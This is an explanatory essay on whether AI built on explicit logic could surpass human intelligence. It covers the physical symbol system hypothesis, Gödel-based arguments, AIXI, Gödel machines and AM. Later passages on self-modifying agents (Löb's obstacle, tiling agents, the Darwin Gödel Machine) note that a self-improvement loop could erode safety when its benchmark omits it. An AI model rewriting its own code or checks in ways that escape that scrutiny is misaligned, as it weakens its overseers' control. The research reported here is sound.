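# Could an AI Built on Explicit Logic Exceed Human Intelligence, and What Would Count as Evidence?

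## What the question means

In symbolic artificial intelligence (symbolic AI), a program manipulates readable symbols, such as statements and rules, according to stated procedures. Its knowledge is written in explicit logic, as sentences in a formal language from which conclusions follow by stated rules. The approach dominated AI research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, and many researchers in the 1960s and 1970s expected it to produce a machine with general intelligence. Its main rival, the neural network, stores knowledge in many numerical weights set during training, which cannot be read as statements.

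The strongest general AI systems of late 2026 are neural networks, often joined to symbolic tools. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, reports that about 45% of the 722 AI-generated mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. This record leaves open whether an older kind of system, built on explicit logic, could come to think better than people. The answer depends on how much "built on explicit logic" covers and on what "could" and "better" mean.

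### A small inference

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program called the advice taker at a conference in 1958. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, gave it an everyday problem: someone is sitting at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. Four of the facts he wrote down were these:

- `at(I, desk)`: I am at the desk.
- `at(desk, home)`: the desk is at home.
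- `at(car, home)`: the car is at home.
- `at(home, county)`: home is in the county.

He added the rule `at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)`, which means that if one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third.

Each fact is called an assertion, and the stored facts and rules together are called the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, derives new statements from it. Here the engine can substitute "I" for x, "desk" for y and "home" for z to get `at(I, home)`. It can then combine this with `at(home, county)` to derive `at(I, county)`, a statement nobody entered.

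An engine that applied the rule to everything would also derive that the car is in the county, which doesn't help find out where I am. This waste is harmless with four facts, but if an engine derived everything it could from millions, the useful conclusion would be hard to find among the irrelevant ones. The system therefore needs a way to search, and usually heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. McCarthy separated this task from deduction. His deduction routine would at first just write down every one-step consequence of the premises it received. The intelligence of the program, "if any", would lie in the procedures that chose those premises. The whole airport problem took 16 premises, and McCarthy conceded that he could not fully explain how the program would collect them.

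The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel raised a different difficulty in the discussion printed with the paper. If "at" means something like "right next to", the rule is false, because a long enough chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. The engine would derive these absurdities even though every step was valid, because valid inference prevents errors in reasoning but doesn't correct a false rule.

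### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made the best-known claim that machinery of this sort could be enough for intelligence. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, arranged into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression must be able to designate something, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect that thing or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system must also be able to interpret expressions, which means carrying out the processes they designate.

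Their hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" here means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. Only sufficiency matters for what explicit logic could achieve. But Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action by the scope of intelligence seen in human beings, and they made no claim about exceeding it.

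They also called their claim "an empirical generalization and not a theorem", and compared it to the germ theory of disease. They had three kinds of evidence. First, programs had succeeded at one task after another. Chess programs, for example, had gone from merely making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs within ten or fifteen years. Second, symbolic models fitted much of what psychologists observed when people solved problems. Third, no rival theory was specific enough to test. This third point no longer holds, because neural networks are a detailed rival that works.

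The hypothesis is more useful here when read strictly, to mean that people can read the symbols and the system's reasoning runs on them. A loose reading makes it almost impossible to refute. Newell and Simon remarked that their symbol systems strongly resemble all general-purpose computers, and neural networks run on such computers, so a neural network's success would count as support for the hypothesis. Newell and Simon were making a stronger claim about how an intelligent machine is organised, but the word "symbol" has come to be used more broadly. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) recounts an earlier complaint by the researchers David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that the idea becomes empty if anything that designates counts as a symbol.

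The philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed this research programme "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. He asked whether GOFAI can produce human-level intelligence in a machine, and whether it is the main method by which brains produce intelligence. McCarthy thought the book conflated these questions. In notes for a *Review of John Haugeland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987), he wrote that the theory behind GOFAI is only that a computer can realise intelligent behaviour. He left the question of how far human thought is digital to psychologists and physiologists, and allowed that hormones might play a non-digital part in it. If McCarthy was right, discoveries about the brain cannot by themselves rule out a symbolic machine more intelligent than its makers.

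### Three versions of the claim

People who say that explicit logic could be enough may mean quite different machines. In the simplest version, people write all the rules and assertions by hand and the machine only reasons with them. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense, is the longest trial of this idea. McCarthy's advice taker also started with hand-written statements, because he argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. But he thought that a system would also need, among other features, the ability to improve nearly all of its own behaviour, including the mechanism that does the improving, if it was to evolve human-level intelligence.

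That points to another version, in which a symbolic system learns or writes its own rules. Inductive logic programming is an established technique for this. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains it with a toy example. Alice is happy, but Bob, Claire and Dave are not. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and only Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. The program searches for a rule that covers Alice and nobody else. "Everyone who enjoys Lego is happy" fails because of Claire, and "every Lego builder is happy" fails because of Bob. "Every Lego builder who enjoys Lego is happy" fits all four people, and the program can add this rule to its knowledge base, which is written in the same language.

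Four people are weak evidence for a general rule about happiness, but searching for the rule is a larger difficulty. The space of possible rules is infinite unless someone restricts it, for instance by limiting the number of variables in a rule, and Cropper and Dumančić call choosing these restrictions a major challenge. People usually choose them and also supply the background facts, so a learned rule can depend heavily on their decisions.

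The remaining version is the hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system, which joins neural networks to symbolic parts. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, gives the usual motive, which is that symbolic systems can be checked but fail in situations their rules do not anticipate, while learned systems adapt well but do not reliably follow hard rules. AlphaGeometry, an example in *Unifying Ontology Construction and Semantic Alignment for Deterministic Enterprise Reasoning at Scale* (2026), uses a neural language model to guide a symbolic engine through the many possible branches of a geometry proof. A simpler hybrid is the basic agent in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026), in which a language model and Lean alternate, the model writing a formal proof and Lean checking it.

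The hand-written and self-taught systems count as built on explicit logic, but a hybrid counts only in part. McCarthy separated deducing from choosing premises, and he expected the intelligence to be in the choosing. In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic engine does the deducing, but the network influences the choice of what to try next. The symbolic part still matters a great deal because it makes the result trustworthy. But a hybrid's success is strong evidence only that hybrids can succeed, and much weaker evidence about what the symbolic part could do alone.

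In an intermediate case, a neural network might write a large body of readable rules that an ordinary inference engine then uses with the network switched off. The finished system reasons by explicit logic and belongs with the other two, but it would be poor evidence that symbolic methods can produce such rules without a neural network.

### Superhuman at what, and possible in what sense

A system is superhuman when it does better than the best people, either at a single task (narrow superhuman ability) or at nearly all intellectual tasks (general superhuman ability). Computers have long had narrow superhuman ability in multiplying large numbers. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, describes a narrow system as one that typically needs human reprogramming when its task or setting changes a little. A general system applies what it has learned to situations unlike those its makers foresaw.

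Goertzel also points out that "human-level" is an odd name for a machine that matches people at everything. Such a machine would keep the computer's existing advantages in arithmetic and algebra, so it would be far beyond people in some respects by the time it matched them in the rest. If that is right, most of the difficulty lies in getting from narrow to general ability, and the step past human level may be comparatively short.

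"Could", in the sense of "possible in principle", should mean that some set of rules, on a computer of finite size, would give better answers than people do in a useful amount of time. The limits matter because a machine with unlimited computing power could solve many problems by trying every possibility, and would hardly need intelligence. Newell and Simon set such machines aside and wrote that, for a system with limited resources, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". Whether anyone is likely to find such rules is a separate question. The hand-written and self-taught versions differ mostly on that question, because people could in theory have typed in any finished set of rules that a program learned.

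Haugeland's later verdict on GOFAI shows that the two questions can have very different answers. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he discussed Bar-Hillel's example of translating "The box was in the pen." A translator sees at once that the pen is a playpen, since a box does not fit inside a fountain pen. A symbolic system might store the sizes of boxes and both kinds of pen but have no way to tell that size is what matters, and trying every combination of facts soon becomes hopeless. If the preceding sentence is about missing microfilm, the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen after all. Haugeland called the results of a generation's work on this problem "never better than dismal", but he knew of no argument that it was unsolvable in principle. He concluded from the history that the approach was misguided, and thought its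 neglect of perception and practical skill was an even stronger objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) accepts that formalising common sense may prove impracticable, but denies that McCarthy's programme is misguided.

A more recent argument has the same limit. In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) holds that explicit reasoning makes up for information that a simplified model of the world leaves out, so richer models need less of it. For example, a traffic light reduces a junction to three colours because drivers cannot track every car, and vehicles that could might not need the light. Sun adds that reasoning cannot recover the difference between two situations once they have the same symbol. This is true of any given set of symbols, but it does not show that no set could be rich enough,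 so the argument bears more on which method engineers will find worthwhile than on what is possible.

### What makes an observation count

An impressive result need not be good evidence. What counts is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if it is false)

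Multiplying the odds given to the hypothesis before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that a purely symbolic system could become generally superhuman. A new symbolic program then proves some textbook theorems. Programs have done that since the 1950s, so the result was likely either way, say 95% if the hypothesis is true and 90% if it is false. The ratio is about 1.06, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 10% to 10.5%. Ten such results would raise it only to about 16% even if they were independent, and results from a single line of research seldom are.

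Now suppose that a symbolic system built for mathematics teaches itself law, with no new rules from its makers, and outperforms good lawyers. If this result had a 20% chance of happening if the hypothesis were true and a 1% chance if it were false, the ratio is 20, and belief in the hypothesis rises from 10% to about 69%. These figures are invented, and people will disagree about the right ones, but anyone who offers a result as evidence should estimate how likely it would have been if the hypothesis were false.

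Some arguments about symbolic systems depend on how much information the systems contain. The standard measure for these arguments is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because with no pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the whole list. The first million digits of pi have a low complexity even though they look random, because a short program computes them. The exact figure depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, however long the output. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every output, and in practice the shortest program anyone has found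 gives only an upper limit.

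## Whether mathematics sets a ceiling on logical systems

No known theorem prevents logical systems from exceeding human intelligence. Other theorems show that no computer can solve certain problems and that some facts about powerful programs cannot be proved. These results limit what designers can guarantee about an intelligent machine far more than how intelligent it can be.

### The universality argument

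In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It follows a finite table of rules, such as "in state 5, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 8". The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure with pen and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it ties an exact definition to an informal idea, but the many attempts to define "fixed procedure" have led to the same set of calculable functions.

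Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, describes a physical version of the thesis, which holds that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. He reasons that everything known in nature obeys quantum mechanics, that a quantum computer could simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If the thesis is true, then because the brain is a physical system, some finite set of rules reproduces everything it does with information, and a symbolic system equal to any human thinker is possible in principle. Running the same rules on a faster computer would make the system superior, since it could do a year's thinking in less than a year.

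Opponents of the physical thesis include the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, mentions his dissent but treats the thesis as widely accepted.

Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't help anyone find the rules or run them. Suppose a machine only has to answer questions of exactly 100 characters from a 30-character alphabet. A table with one good answer for each possible question would be a sufficient rule system, but it would need about 10^148 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A cell-by-cell simulation of a brain would be far smaller, but somebody would first have to measure the brain in enough detail.

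The rules of that simulation would describe voltages and chemicals, so a person could read every one and still not know what the simulated brain was thinking about. The same method turns any neural network into a list of rules for multiplying and adding numbers. The universality argument therefore supports symbolic AI only if the term covers everything a computer does. It answers the objection that rules are too weak to produce intelligence, but it doesn't show whether a compact set of rules about things people recognise would be enough.

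### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The universality argument assumes that human thought is computable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later Penrose tried to refute that assumption with a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For any such system F, Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G(F), that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G(F), it would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that F can carry out. But that is equivalent to proving the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), which means G(F) is true.

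Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this as follows:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. People can see that this sentence is true.
4. The machine is therefore not an adequate model of the mind, and since it could have been any machine, no machine is.

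Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of Penrose's version, which relies on self-knowledge. Suppose a formal system F captures my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, which means it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though it was supposed to prove everything I could work out from the assumption.

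One reply is that people do not know as much as step 3 claims. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this too. A person gets further than F only by establishing that F is consistent, and nobody could expect to do that for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If people are machines, the same limit applies to them, and their confidence in their own reasoning doesn't prove that it is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege was confident in the axioms on which he based arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

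*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) recounts Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not find truths by a method that they could know to be sound. This conclusion allows for the possibility that they use a sound method too complicated for them to recognise as sound. Penrose excluded that possibility with a further premise, that the procedures available to mathematicians ought all to be knowable, but a defender of machine intelligence can deny that premise.

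Another reply gives up consistency, a suggestion that *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) credits to Turing. Gödel's theorem restricts only consistent systems, and people often contradict themselves. A computer can follow its program perfectly and still print false guesses about arithmetic, and the theorem doesn't limit which guesses it prints. Inconsistency is a problem for symbolic AI in particular, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A system that stores fallible beliefs as assertions therefore needs some way to isolate or withdraw the bad ones.

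It is also easy to build a machine that proves the missing sentence. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) describes doing this by adding G(F) to F as a new axiom. The stronger system has its own Gödel sentence, but a program can keep adding each new one. Lucas could reply that every machine in the series still cannot prove some true sentence, but every person has a similar limit. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley's example was, in effect, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but this does not show that they are more intelligent than Lucas.

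According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose not fully convincing, but they agree less about where the mistake lies. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every machine or there are arithmetic problems nobody can ever solve. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) agrees with him that the theorems alone do not refute mechanism.

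The dispute matters less for symbolic AI than it seems. If Lucas was right, his argument applies equally to neural networks, since they also run on digital computers. A machine could still outperform people at law, chemistry and most of mathematics, even if it could not prove some sentences constructed specifically to be unprovable for it.

Genewein and colleagues list Gödel's theorem among the limits on any superintelligence, along with the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the time that real experiments take, and the computational difficulty of some kinds of problem. They warn that such limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Results on computational difficulty, for instance, often describe the worst case, while approximate methods do well on the cases that arise in practice. All of these limits apply to people too,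 and they consider it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence.

### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

If human intelligence isn't the ceiling, one can ask what is. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, and he and Shane Legg later derived from it a general measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat an agent as anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Its intelligence is its average success over all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more:

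Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here Υ (upsilon) is the score of agent π. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The weights strongly affect the score. Suppose there are two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores about 0.113. An agent that earns 0.8 in both scores about 0.101, so the less versatile agent scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decision-makers across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Another problem is that K depends on the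 choice of programming language. The effect is negligible for long programs but can reorder short ones, which dominate the sum.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score, which is a weighted average across environments, although a specialist can beat it in a particular environment. It treats every program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis, discards those that do not fit what it has seen, and gives shorter ones more weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way. After the digits 0101010101, for example, a program that alternates forever outweighs a longer one that prints these ten digits and then only 1s, so AIXI expects another 0.

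AIXI does little to decide between symbolic AI and neural networks, because supporters of both can claim that their approach approximates it. It seems to support symbolic AI because it reasons with explicit hypotheses by stated rules. But Genewein and colleagues also use it to support neural networks, describing the training of a huge network to predict text as a resource-limited approximation of how AIXI predicts.

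No computer can run AIXI. AIXI tests each hypothesis by checking the output of a program, but some programs run forever without producing their next digit. Turing proved that no procedure can always distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can get closer to AIXI's weights by running more programs for longer, but in general it cannot determine how close it is. The Legg–Hutter score is also uncomputable, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes a practical test that only approximates it. There are computable approximations to AIXI too, but the brute-force ones need very rapidly increasing computation for steady gains in intelligence.

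AIXI also cannot treat its own hardware or code as part of the world it acts on, a weakness that matters for machines that improve themselves. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so no environment it considers can contain it. Genewein and colleagues report a recent extension of the theory that addresses this.

### Legg's limit on simple predictors

The predicting half of AIXI, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, fits into a few lines of mathematics. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no predictor a computer can run could be both as short and as general.

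Legg's predictors read the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and considered only sequences that some program can generate.

Every predictor of binary digits fails on some sequence, which can be constructed by repeatedly taking the predictor's next guess and writing down the opposite digit. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence starts with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next and the second digit is 0. It then guesses 0, and the third digit is 1. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the resulting sequence, 101010…, is a very simple pattern.

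The program that generates the bad sequence is the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to defeat it would be among those it was supposed to learn.

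Predictors this powerful exist with a complexity only slightly above n. Legg's example runs every program of up to n bits and follows one that agrees with the digits seen so far. Legg writes into it the exact number of programs that keep producing digits forever, so that it can stop waiting for programs that have stalled. That number takes about n bits to write down, and no general procedure can calculate it.

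Legg's other main theorem is that, for large enough n, a formal system contains no proof that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it did, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor named in that proof. Apart from a fixed part that describes the formal system, the search program needs only enough bits to write n, or about 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. It would thus be a short description of a predictor that, by the earlier theorem, has no short description, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that "large enough" is on the order of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of ordinary text.

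This rules out building symbolic AI as a short, transparent learning program with a proof that it will learn any pattern of moderate complexity. A designer who insists on full generality must give up both the brevity and the proof. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

However, only sequences that are practically impossible to compute demand a complex predictor. Legg also proved that, given enough computation, a single simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps for all large n. A designer who excludes the harder sequences can therefore have a predictor that is both simple and proven to work. Legg's theorem that some sequences demand complex predictors does not show that an intelligent machine needs an enormous hand-written knowledge base.

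The simple predictor takes extremely long to run, so the trade-off returns when time is limited. Legg notes that the same argument works if complexity includes the amount of computation required. Any predictor then fails on some sequence that takes little more computation to generate than the predictor takes to run. This applies to neural networks as much as to symbolic systems, and to people as well if human thought is computable. Legg extends his results to agents that learn from rewards, because choosing good actions requires predicting their effects.

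None of this prevents proofs about particular machines. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. Fox finds that the theorem does not in general support some researchers' inference that no one could ever decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent or safe. Even when no general procedure can answer a question for every program, a designer can write a specific program for which the question is easy to answer.

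### The Gödel machine

A symbolic system that can rewrite itself can start simple. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents the most rigorous plan for such a system, called a Gödel machine. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, the resources each operation uses, and a utility function, which scores how well the machine is doing. The axioms include probability theory, so the machine can reason under uncertainty.

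The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of one particular kind of theorem:

expected utility if the machine switches to the new code now > expected utility if it keeps its present code and goes on searching

When the machine finds such a proof and still has time to act on it, it runs the new code, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality covers every better rewrite the machine might find if it waited, so proving the inequality shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent.

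Some proofs of this kind are easy because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one. It might prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the brief time it takes to install the change. Or, if its axioms describe a world in which pressing a lever always brings a reward, a short proof would show that it should stop its preparations and press the lever.

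Useful proofs become scarce outside such simple worlds. Gödel's theorem shows that some truths are unprovable, but the practical obstacles are worse. Whether a change helps usually depends on facts about the world that nobody has written down as axioms. The search is also slow because Schmidhuber's proof searcher divides its time among possible proof-writing programs and gives longer ones exponentially less. If the programming language had only two instructions, a proof-writing program 100 instructions long would get about one part in 10^30 of the time. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor stays constant as problems get harder, but a factor of 10^30 makes the search unusable in practice.

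Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a change's value exists, people cannot do much about it either. But people often adopt a change because it worked when they tried it. A Gödel machine can also use observations, because it can add what it reads from its own memory to a proof as a theorem. But it must then prove, from its axioms about probability, that the evidence justifies the change, while an engineer can keep the faster version without such a proof.

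### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A machine that relies on proof faces a subtler difficulty when it has to judge a successor that also relies on proof. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic. Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T can already prove.

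Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, or equivalently that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove this if it is consistent. So T cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even if all its proofs are correct.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to self-modification. Suppose a program acts only after proving in the formal system T that the action is safe, and it can build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The program can prove that its successor will act only on a proof of safety in T. To approve the successor, it must also get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", for actions it cannot list in advance. Löb's theorem rules out that step. The program could approve a successor that uses a weaker logic that T can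 prove consistent, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found formal systems that avoid this decline, though with odd side effects. In one, the program ends up believing that standard set theory is contradictory. Careless repairs can cause worse problems. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task for ever because each version of the agent proves that a later version will do it.

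The obstacle probably affects some rewrites of a Gödel machine more than others. The machine has to compare two courses of action, so it may be able to justify a change that speeds up one routine without changing the routine's outputs. A change to its methods of proof is harder to justify, because the benefit depends on later actions whose value the machine has not yet proved.

The difficulty also depends on the demand for certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain agents of this kind would have no incentive to modify themselves. One proof assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other, and they call it unsatisfying because it relies mostly on that assumption. Symbolic systems can reason with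 probabilities too, so Löb's theorem is a serious problem for one style of symbolic AI, not all of it.

### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving a change to an AI system will help is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, an extra testing tool might help one programming agent but confuse another. Their system therefore makes the change and measures the result.

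It began with one programming agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined its own failures on a set of programming tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

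Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They also checked whether the improvements carried over to other language models and to the benchmark an agent had not evolved on.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
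| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the new model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains with new models and on the other benchmark make it unlikely that the system had merely adapted to quirks of its test, although the gain in the last row is much smaller than the rest. The improvements were ordinary engineering, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. In a comparison run, the first agent made all the changes without benefiting from them itself, and progress soon tapered off. The system also made less progress when it kept only its latest version. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. A Gödel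 machine would have needed a proof in advance that accepting these lower scores would lead to better results later.

Zhang and colleagues kept the language model fixed, along with the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The system is poor evidence for symbolic AI because a neural network proposed and wrote every change, even though the changes were readable code. It is better evidence that a system can improve itself to some extent without proof. Testing gives weaker guarantees than proof, however, and Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits something important, such as safety, the loop could make the system worse in that respect over the generations.

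Other systems loosen some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit their own self-improvement procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original criterion, which judges a rewrite by all its consequences. However, the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates those consequences from trials, while a Gödel machine would have to prove them.

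## AM and Eurisko: programs that invented their own concepts and rules

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on a neural network to propose its changes. Decades earlier, the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build programs that could make discoveries and improve themselves using only readable rules. His program AM invented mathematical concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, also invented and revised its own rules, and it helped him win a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. AM and Eurisko are the best-known early attempts at a symbolic system that teaches itself.

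### How AM worked

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, such as equality and deleting an item from a set. These did not include number or proof. Each concept was a record with 25 possible entries, including a definition, examples, generalisations and a score called its worth. Most entries were blank at first. AM filled them in, checked them and created new concepts along the way.

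About 250 heuristics guided this work. One was that if a concept has very few examples, a more general version may be more interesting. Another was that if some but not most examples of X are also examples of Y, AM should create a new concept for the things that are both. A heuristic could fill in an entry, create a concept or add a task to a list called the agenda.

Every task on the agenda came with one or more reasons for doing it, and each reason had a numerical rating. AM ranked the tasks with one formula:

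priority = strength of the reasons × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the type of entry + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

AM calculated the overall strength of the reasons for a task by taking the square root of the sum of their squared ratings, then adjusting the result to a fixed scale. Before that adjustment, ratings of 100, 100 and 200 combine to about 245 rather than their sum of 400, so one strong reason can outweigh several weak ones. AM repeatedly chose the task with the highest priority, and that priority also determined how much time and memory the task could use. A typical run completed about 200 tasks in about an hour of computing time.

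### From equality to prime numbers

AM arrived at numbers by searching for examples of equal structures. It found very few, so it tried looser versions of equality, one of which treated two structures as equivalent if they had the same size. AM then looked for a standard form that would make any two structures of the same size identical. It found one by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that any collection of three things became (T T T). These collections of Ts work as whole numbers. Joining two of them is addition, and AM reached multiplication in four different ways.

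Running multiplication backwards gives all the collections of numbers whose product is a given number, and merging those collections gives that number's divisors. AM then applied another general heuristic, which was to look at the inputs that produce extreme results when a function's results can be put in order. It therefore looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors, only the number 1 with exactly one, 24 numbers with two, and 11 with three.

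All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. For example, 49 has the divisors 1, 7 and 49, and its square root, 7, has only 1 and 7. AM calculated that this pattern was unlikely to be a coincidence and raised its score for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call them "Primes". AM had isolated the concept and rated it highly, but the user, who already knew about prime numbers, recognised what it was.

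AM went on to conjecture that every number above 1 is the product of a unique collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It also produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It labelled the first conjecture useful and the second "cute but useless". A single heuristic produced these labels, though they resemble mathematical taste. AM had found primes by studying divisors, so the heuristic added a prediction to AM's entry for primes that conjectures linking them to multiplication or division would be useful. Goldbach's conjecture is about addition, so the prediction did not cover it. AM proved neither statement and had checked each on only about two dozen examples.

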